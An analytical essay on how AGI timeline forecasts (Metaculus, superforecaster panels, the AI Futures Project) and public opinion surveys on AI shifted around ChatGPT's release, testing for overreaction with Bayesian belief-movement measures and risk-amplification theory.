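Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one, on "weak AGI", requires a single system that can do a short list of tasks, such as solving the maths section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a system that can assemble a car from instructions, show expertise in many fields and pass a two-hour Turing test in which a human questioner tries to expose it as a machine.

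According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median date on the stricter question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, ending in early 2023. Medians in an analysis by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute show that most of this shift had happened by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

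| Date of forecast | Median for weak AGI | Median for the stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| About a year before the last row | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The forecast on the stricter question shortened by 26 years, about 17 of them before ChatGPT was released, and the forecast on the easier question shortened by 17 years, about 14 of them before the release. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) placed the turning point between December 2021 and early 2022, after a year in which the forecast date on the stricter question had moved later. One could not think of anything important that happened in December 2021, since the models that most impressed researchers came out a few months later.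 Another thought the data were too noisy to identify a specific month.

A third commenter fitted a line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022. The predicted date was getting 16 years closer each year, and the line put the arrival of AGI at Halloween 2023. Extrapolating forecasts this way should not work if forecasters already allow for changes they can foresee.

Particular events did move the median quickly. In April 2022, after about a week of striking AI papers, an anonymous writer called on leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound a "fire alarm" over short timelines. The median forecast for weak AGI fell from 2043 to 2039 within a week. The writer later retracted the post, but the median didn't go back up, and by the end of October it stood at 2028.

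### New forecasters and newer forecasts

The Decoder reports that the number of people forecasting weak AGI grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 in early 2023. In the spring of 2022, it rose by a quarter in one month, from 284 to 354. People who join a forecasting site after reading about an impressive new model probably expect faster progress than existing forecasters do.

Metaculus describes its community prediction as the median of users' forecasts "weighted by recency". This is reasonable because many people make one forecast and never return, and their old entries reflect little of what is known now. But it also means that a burst of new entries can outweigh a much larger number of old ones.

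Suppose nine forecasters give the years 2040, 2044, 2048 and so on up to 2072, so that the median is 2056. A new model comes out, and six people join who all say 2035. The median of the 15 forecasts is now 2044. If the site also counts each new forecast three times, the newcomers have 18 of the 27 votes and the median drops to 2035. The date has fallen by 21 years and nobody has changed their mind. (The numbers are invented, and so is the weight of three.)

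To measure how much of the median's fall from 2057 to 2031 came from forecasters changing their minds, one would have to include only those who forecast both before and after it, and weight them equally. The published medians aren't calculated this way, so they don't show how far a typical forecaster moved.

### Panels with mostly the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute came close to comparing forecasts before and after a major model release by accident. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and debated forecasts until 31 October 2022. The institute sent them a follow-up survey between November and February, and ChatGPT came out while they were answering it.

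Only one question related to advanced AI appeared in the same form in both the tournament and the survey. Participants estimated the probability that world output in any year before 2100 would exceed that of every earlier year by at least 15%, which the institute used as a sign of transformative AI. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%. The medians show no visible jump after ChatGPT's release, but the comparison is weak. The tournament figures come from 34 superforecasters and 10 experts, and the survey figures from 78 and 58. Some people also answered the survey before ChatGPT came out.

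In the other questions, a change of wording can easily look like a change of mind. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the survey, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though that allowed 20 more years. Their estimate was lower because the survey set a harder test, not because they had become more sceptical. It defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy just as deeply.

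According to one tournament team's notes, members disagreed about how much weight to give recent progress. Some had very short timelines because they projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others looked back at some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI, which had often been wrong.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) did raise its forecast. In late 2022 its members had put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%. In January 2023 a very similar set of people gave 50% by about 2041, on average. That roughly doubles the odds, so by Bayes' rule they treated what they had learned as about twice as likely if AGI was coming within 20 years as if it wasn't. Their reasons included more time to think through the arguments, extensive use of the latest systems, and news that Microsoft might invest more in OpenAI. The first reason involves no new event, and the second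 is the kind of experience that made British workers less worried about AI in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment. The members still disagreed widely, and their individual dates ranged from 2034 to 2060.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at AI conferences about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and, according to one of the tournament teams, 2059 in the 2022 survey. It dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT. The 2023 survey invited authors from more conferences, which could explain part of the change. The wording of the question made a bigger difference than the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation, instead of every task, the answer was 2116.

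The Forecasting Research Institute has produced a steadier series by surveying a panel since 2025. Panellists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these people changed their rating by no more than a point. Of the full group, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

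In the same survey, experts and superforecasters estimated when AGI would arrive, defined as affordable AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their forecasts assumed that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are far later than Metaculus's forecast of 2031, but that forecast was for a different milestone. The panel had not been asked about AGI under this definition before.

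### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Many of the best-known forecasters pushed back their predicted dates during 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, had moved from 2027 to 2028 before his group published its scenario. The median dates from Metaculus and the prominent forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved further out that year.

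In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained why he had cut from 25% to 15% his estimate of the chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029. By METR's measure, progress had sped up, with the length of task that AI could complete doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But he had thought that much larger training runs might already have produced a model able to complete eight-hour tasks half the time, and they hadn't. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible.

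Early in 2026 Greenblatt raised the estimate again, to between 26% and 30%. The AI Futures Project also shortened its timelines that spring, then reported in August that they had hardly changed. It made by far its largest change on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its contributors now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish contributor, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

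Their main new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself might account for about 80% of the extra speed. Taken together, those figures mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been:

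speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Both inputs are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the calculated speed-up is only 1.08. METR also removed from the public version of its report the evidence that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

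### How much movement is too much

Economists have a way to test whether people change their minds too much without knowing what evidence they saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who learns should become more certain on average. A person who keeps changing their mind and ends up no more certain is probably responding to noise. They define two quantities for a series of probabilities:

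movement = the sum of (new belief − old belief)²

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single step from belief p to belief q. A little algebra shows that:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

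A Bayesian's current belief is the average of the beliefs they might hold next, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. The belief starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two outcomes of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, equal to the starting uncertainty.

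Now take an invented forecaster who is asked whether AI will reach some milestone by 2030.

| What happens | Belief | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | | 0.16 |
| Impressive model released | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Disappointing model released | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Striking demonstration | 60% | 0.1225 | 0.24 |
| Quiet year | 35% | 0.0625 | 0.2275 |
| Deadline passes without the milestone | 0% | 0.1225 | 0 |

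Total movement is 0.46, while uncertainty fell by 0.16, so this person moved almost three times as much as a Bayesian would on average. This suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it. A Bayesian's movement can't be negative and has to average 0.16, so it could exceed 0.46 up to about 35% of the time. In the coin example, half of all paths move more than the average even though the person makes no mistakes. A single path is strong evidence of overreaction only when it moves much more than this one, so researchers average over many questions.

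The 2019 paper compared how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell for 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half, which suggests a personal habit. Random reporting errors would have had to be implausibly large to explain the result.

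*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) describes one way this could happen. In its model, people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so their beliefs reflect the latest signals and never settle, which is very close to a recency effect.

### Applying the test to AI

This test doesn't apply to the Metaculus jump, because the medians are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a perfect Bayesian. A date also has no natural scale. Suppose someone thinks there is a 45% chance of AGI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2057, because they expect it either soon or very late. If their chance for 2031 rises by five points, their median moves 26 years earlier.

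The test is also unreliable when a panel's members change from month to month, because it is designed to follow one person's beliefs. Unresolved questions hide errors too. A forecaster who jumps from 50% to 95% after every impressive demonstration passes the test at that stage, because the movement of 0.2025 is matched by an equal fall in uncertainty. The error shows up only once the questions resolve and half of the predicted events have not happened. And because everyone reacts to the same few model releases, a thousand AI forecasters may provide little more independent evidence than ten.

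Greenblatt's three estimates are probabilities for the same deadline, so their movement, the sum of the squared changes, can be calculated. He went from 25% to 15% and then to 26%, a movement of 0.022, while his uncertainty rose very slightly. He may have overreacted and then returned almost to where he began, but he could equally have received one piece of discouraging evidence and then one piece of encouraging evidence. Two changes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

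*Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* applied the test to 199 of the site's AI questions and could not reject Bayesian updating. This result offers limited reassurance because the analysis tested each question separately and then averaged the results, which could easily miss a small bias shared by all of them. In the published averages, movement was 0.0219 and the fall in uncertainty was 0.0144, so forecasts moved about 50% more than Bayesian updating would predict. That figure is only suggestive, because many of the questions were unresolved and some seem to have asked for dates or quantities.

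### Whether the jumps improved accuracy

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, so evidence on accuracy must come from shorter-term forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the group's views fully reflected the shift toward early dates.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
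|---|---|---|
| Very hard maths problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
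| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on most of the tests and predicted only about half the actual revenue, so they were not carried away by hype about what AI could do. They overestimated public concern the most, perhaps because they were so concerned themselves. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no better at predicting the following year than those who expected it later.

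The evidence is stronger that forecasters who changed their forecasts little underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that participants in its 2022 tournament underestimated how well AI would score on three tests by June 2025, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. The institute's steadier panel also underestimated progress in 2026. When the survey opened in April, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

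If forecasts made before 2023 were generally too late, the forecast dates on Metaculus were right to move earlier, and some of that shift was a correction people should have made sooner. Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating leads to the same expectation. But forecasters could have overcorrected, going from much too late to much too early, so the earlier errors don't show that the shift was the right size.

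The reversals are the best reason to suspect overreaction. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and by August the median forecast for weak AGI had dropped from 2050 to 2032. Over the next 14 months it climbed back to 2047. Forecasters may have been disappointed that GPT-3 had no successor yet, but a slow year is weak evidence for a 15-year delay. Few people were forecasting then, so newcomers could have caused part of the swing. Newcomers cannot explain the same pattern in 2025 and 2026, when named individuals moved their dates later after a disappointing model and earlier again after impressive ones.

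Metaculus's track record on AI questions gives little support to the view that the jump was justified. On yes-or-no AI questions resolved up to March 2023, the community's average error score was about 0.23 (lower is better), according to *exploring metaculus community predictions*. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Questions with more excess movement also had worse scores, but this correlation may be due to chance, since it rests on 33 questions and was the only significant one among 17 measures. Commenters also pointed out that surprising events make a question harder and make people revise more, even if every revision is sensible.

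Forecasters could both overreact to new releases and correct their forecasts too late. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) concludes that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Such people would respond too much to each striking demonstration, which is weak evidence by itself, and too little to years of steady improvement, which is strong evidence. Their forecasts would shift after every release and still predict progress too late on average.

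### Reacting to events and reacting to trends

This suggests that forecasters should do better when they respond to a measured trend than to a single model. The AI Futures Project's spring 2026 update allows a rough comparison, because Kokotajlo changed two numbers for different reasons. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's task length from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new measurements. He also reduced the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", which Anthropic had just released.

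A simple extrapolation shows how much each change mattered, though his own model is more complicated. Growing from 1.5 hours to three working years, about 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings. That takes 66 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months, and 48 months if each takes 4, a difference of 18 months. Reducing the target to one working year removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves another 6 months at the faster rate. About three-quarters of the shift therefore came from the faster trend and a quarter from his impression of one model.

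The impression may have been sound. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, and a model that is more useful than its score suggests is evidence about that. But while others can check the doubling time against METR's data, they can't check how much weight the impression deserved.

Recency can still bias forecasters who use trends, because they have to choose how far back to look. METR's figures gave a doubling time of about seven months over the whole record and less than five in 2025. In Redwood Research's 2025 post, Greenblatt predicted 170 days for the next two years, slower than the latest rate. By the following spring, the AI Futures Project's measurements pointed to about 120 to 135 days, so giving more weight to the most recent data would have worked better in this case. A trend also covers only what its tests measure,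 and another of Greenblatt's readers complained that the tests cover a small part of real software work.

The rate of progress at Anthropic had been rising for a year, but forecasters updated in November, when one report made the trend hard to ignore. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argued that many of them were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace of development. He also worried that some people had gone too far and now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

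The group's own measures also differ. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo still put measured progress at about 75% of the pace in "AI 2027". Four months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario. Both can be true, because the first compares results and the second compares how much AI helps produce them. But the second calculation depends on METR's guess of 80%.

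Even so, the November jump is easier to judge than the one on Metaculus. The same few people made the forecasts before and after it, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had published their expectations in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. If the result is correct, it should change their minds a good deal, because their model gave it less than a 4% chance. It is still unclear how likely METR would have been to report such a figure if AI were speeding up research much less, but later measurements of the same models can help to answer this.

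## Public opinion surveys before and after ChatGPT

The median forecast on Metaculus could move because new forecasters had joined. Pollsters have less trouble with this because they choose whom to ask. Several surveys of public opinion on AI ran both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most showed that people had become more wary, but it is much harder to show that ChatGPT was the reason.

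### What repeated surveys can show

A panel survey asks the same people again, so it shows who changed their mind, though the people who keep answering may be unusual. Repeated cross-sections ask a new sample the same question each time. They can show a shift in overall opinion, but they show no change if 10% of people start worrying and another 10% stop.

Researchers can make a sharper comparison when an event happens during a survey. People who answered the day before should be much like those who answered the day after, except that they hadn't heard the news. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points.

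Nearly all the before-and-after evidence on AI comes from repeated cross-sections. The Danish study of ChatGPT and healthcare followed the same people from 2022 to 2024, but most AI panels began too late to record opinion before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, draws its samples from a standing panel, but its published trend compares whole samples rather than tracking how individuals' answers changed.

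No published study seems to have compared answers from just before and just after ChatGPT's launch. The Forecasting Research Institute had a survey open at the time, but its medians combine answers from before and after the launch. The sociologist Jason Jones surveyed Americans about AI every week from 2020 until April 2022, seven months before the launch. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes the daily survey he started two years later.

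### More capable but less welcome

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including detecting fake news, granting loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share of answers that only a human should decide rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

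The rise in outright rejection slightly overstates the shift, because the milder answer, "rather not acceptable", became a little less common. Together, the two negative answers rose from 47% to 52%. Average acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both numbers).

None of these decisions involves a chatbot. The survey explained AI with examples such as Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and asked people to disregard fictional systems such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. ChatGPT's writing ability is weak evidence about software that scores loan applications, so it alone would not justify much change in opinion. But 45% of the second sample had tried ChatGPT, and some of them had probably seen it state falsehoods confidently, which is a fair reason to want a human involved.

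Baumann and colleagues also report that the gap between men and women widened for medical decisions, but the gap averaged over all seven decisions was not significant in either year.

Two American surveys came closer to measuring how capable people thought AI was, which the Swiss survey did not ask. Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked nearly 500 people in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023 about AGI, which they defined as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. The 2023 sample agreed more strongly that AGI was possible and disagreed more strongly that it should have the same rights as a human. Both samples slightly favoured building it, and the small drop in support was not statistically significant.

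Part of this change could come from a different sampling method. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) explains that Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so the researchers found their second sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Prolific users may follow technology more closely than the average American.

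The other American survey, on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), asks about AI that could have feelings. It had one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. In June 2022, between the first two waves, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and ChatGPT came out five months later. By 2023 people attributed more of a mind to AI and cared more about its welfare, but also felt more threatened by it. Their median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

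Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* reports that support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. If the two waves had similar sample sizes, chance alone could plausibly produce a rise of about four points at most.

The two American surveys seem to disagree about rights and bans. Moral concern for AI rose in the AIMS survey, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while Jones and Skiena's respondents became more opposed to equal rights for AGI. "Sentient" may suggest something that can suffer, and "legal rights" is narrower than "the same rights as a human being". In AIMS, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, but Jones and Skiena's sample slightly favoured building AGI. These differences are much larger than most changes over time, so a trend means little unless the question wording stays the same.

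Someone who learns that a technology is more powerful than they thought has reason to expect more from it and to worry more about it. So when belief in what AI can do rises while acceptance falls, that doesn't show a bias, and neither hype nor alarm alone explains it.

### Did American concern fade?

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer. The figures by age group come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

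| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | More concerned, 18–29 | More concerned, 30–49 | More concerned, 50–64 | More concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
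| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The 2021 question included a short explanation of AI that Pew later dropped, so the safest comparisons start with the December 2022 survey. That survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch and found almost the same level of concern as the year before. Concern rose 14 points over the next seven or eight months. Many people had probably not heard of ChatGPT in December. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?* (2024) reports that little more than half of adults in the Netherlands knew of it in the early months, and only one in ten had used it.

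If the jump came from memories of a few striking events, it should have shrunk as those memories faded. In the invented example of two towns and a flood, with δ at 0.8, the flood's effect halved in about three years. At that rate, concern would have fallen from 52% to about 45% by 2026, but it was still 52%.

Lasting concern doesn't rule out a memory effect, because new models and incidents kept reminding people about AI. But we would also expect concern to last if people had learned something in 2023 that remained true.

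Opinion also moved in opposite directions within the steady total. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell in every survey after 2023, from 59% to 47%, reversing three-quarters of the earlier rise. The share of this group who were mainly excited rose only from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so most of the change was toward feeling equally concerned and excited. Over three years, about a fifth of the people in a 15-year age group are replaced by younger people, but that would explain only about two points of the 12-point fall.

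Fading memories could produce this pattern, but so could getting used to AI or finding it useful. It is also unclear why memories would fade in this group but hardly at all among people over 65.

Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% to 55% over the same period. Expected job losses may partly explain this, since the share of this group who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But they can't be the whole explanation, because that share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, while their concern fell.

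Wider use of AI didn't reduce national concern either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that roughly a quarter of adults now use chatbots every day, yet more people expect AI to affect society negatively than positively. In Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT made people less worried. If that effect lasts, something else must have offset it in the United States.

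### Countries where views improved

Unlike in the United States, opinion of AI improved in Germany. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found that the share of Germans who view AI positively rose from 27% in 2023 to 37% in 2025, especially in groups that had been more sceptical. Germans had access to the same AI models as Americans, so the models alone can't explain the difference. Differences in the survey questions could account for some of it.

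*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same people in the Netherlands repeatedly through 2023. Of the 1,212 people analyzed, 56% had heard of ChatGPT by January or February. In each of the next three waves, 28% to 39% of those who hadn't yet heard of it learned about it, which implies that nearly nine in ten knew of it by autumn. Over the year, people came to expect ChatGPT to have a smaller effect on society, and their views of that effect became slightly more positive. News exposure made no detectable difference to these views.

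This trend is the opposite of what a panic would produce, but the panel includes no responses from before ChatGPT's launch. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT were asked about its effects, so people who learned of it later joined the group over time. The statistical model accounted for lasting differences between individuals, which makes it less likely that these newcomers caused the whole trend.

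### Who joins the conversation

Newcomers can shift the mood on social media, as they can on Metaculus. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users posted between its launch and 1 February 2023. They used a language model to classify each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT and infer users' occupations from their profiles. About 31% of the tweets were positive, 51% neutral and 18% negative.

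People whose jobs require programming skills tended to join the discussion early, while those whose jobs require a lot of writing joined later and were less likely to post positive tweets. One burst of criticism came after a user described on 10 December how they had published a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Many of the critics were writers, editors and art directors.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion became more critical mainly because more sceptical people joined it, not because early users changed their minds. A regression of each user's average attitude on when they joined showed that later arrivals were less positive, but the evidence that early users didn't change their minds is weak. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the same people's tweets in December and January. The average user posted only 2.4 tweets about ChatGPT,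 so many had little opportunity to reveal a change. Someone who first tweeted in January might also have been enthusiastic in December, then heard about the chatbot's mistakes before posting.

The difference was also small. If the regression measures time in days, people who joined two months later scored about 0.06 lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

Pew's 14-point jump is harder to attribute to newcomers, because respondents don't decide when to enter the survey. People who follow AI closely can dominate an online discussion for weeks, but they are only a small part of a representative sample.

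### Why a long gap cannot isolate one event

The Swiss surveys were 17 months apart, and the American surveys on AGI and sentient AI were about two years apart. Between the Swiss surveys alone, the news covered Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, new image generators, ChatGPT, the more powerful GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a statement by leading researchers about the risk of extinction. Researchers can't tell from the difference between two surveys how much each event contributed. A six-point rise could come from one event with a lasting six-point effect, from one that added 12 points and then half faded, or from a ten-point rise followed by an unrelated four-point fall.

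There was only one Swiss survey before ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether acceptance was already falling. Pew's evidence is better, because concern was almost flat between its first two surveys and then rose within a much shorter period. But GPT-4, the open letter and the statement on extinction all appeared in that period. The December result suggests that ChatGPT's launch had little immediate effect on concern, but it doesn't show which of the later events raised it.

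Events unrelated to AI can also affect these survey results. In Jones's daily survey, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats have since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful technology when their party is in charge.

By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered that survey. On a scale from −3 to 3, average support for further AI development was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Jones's old weekly survey had ended in April 2022 at the equivalent of 0.48. Support may therefore have returned to its level before ChatGPT, though the two surveys worded the question differently.

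Jones estimates that support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then began to fall. The margin of error on that date runs from mid-March to late May, long enough to include many AI announcements. He also used a model designed to detect a change of slope rather than a sudden drop, so it is better suited to finding gradual disillusionment than the shock of one event.

Even a daily survey needs many respondents to isolate the effect of a single event. Jones questions 11 people a day, so comparing the 30 days before an event with the 30 days after gives him about 330 people on each side. A shift of less than about eight points on a yes-or-no question could easily be chance. He would need about 300 people a day to detect a three-point shift from one week to the next, which would cost roughly $120 a day at his current rate of 40 cents per answer.

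## News coverage and the social amplification of AI scares

Few people have seen an AI system fail badly, so the public probably hears about AI accidents mostly from journalists, experts and social media. Two theories describe how a minor event can become a major scare as people pass on the news, and how a serious danger can go almost unnoticed.

### How a signal grows or fades

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to hazards that technical experts consider minor. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power.

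They compared society to a stereo receiver. An event produces signals, such as a measurement, a photograph or a rumour. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends notice some of these signals and miss others, interpret what they notice, and pass on a changed version. Kasperson and colleagues call these people and institutions "amplification stations", though a station can also weaken a signal. Four features of the information affect how much a signal grows:

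- how much of it there is;
- how much people dispute it;
- how dramatic it is;
- what symbols people attach to it, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear power.

The reaction also depends on what people think an event shows about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its "signal value". A train crash can kill many people but cause little public alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause much more alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

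These reactions can affect people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%. Similarly, after an accident at one AI company, its competitors could lose customers or the whole industry could face new rules.

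Signals can also fade. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking and indoor radon, well-documented dangers that attracted relatively little public interest. Some information never reaches journalists. In 1984, when people were very worried about chemicals in food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the risks of the pesticide ethylene dibromide. The agency concentrated on food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol was also exposing people to the chemical through the air.

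The theory predicts that the reaction to an AI incident will depend heavily on how new and ominous the incident seems, and only partly on how much harm it did. That prediction is hard to test, because a researcher can call any strong reaction amplification and any weak one attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, says it has never been clear whether the theory is about exaggerated coverage or about the risk itself.

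Calling a reaction exaggerated requires a baseline. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, but they still started from experts' assessments. Experts disagree too much about AI for their assessments to serve as a baseline. Their theory of social amplification also drew on early evidence that media coverage shapes people's estimates of how common different causes of death are, but Pachur's later analysis mostly failed to confirm this effect.

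### How a belief can feed itself

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) focused on why people come to agree. In an availability cascade, repeating a claim makes it easier to recall and more plausible, so more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein argue that two motives usually drive this process together.

One motive is to learn from others. In their example, Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but trusts Ames. Cotton would have dismissed the idea if only one person had believed it, but takes it seriously because two do. Douglas and Entin then accept it too because everyone they know seems convinced.

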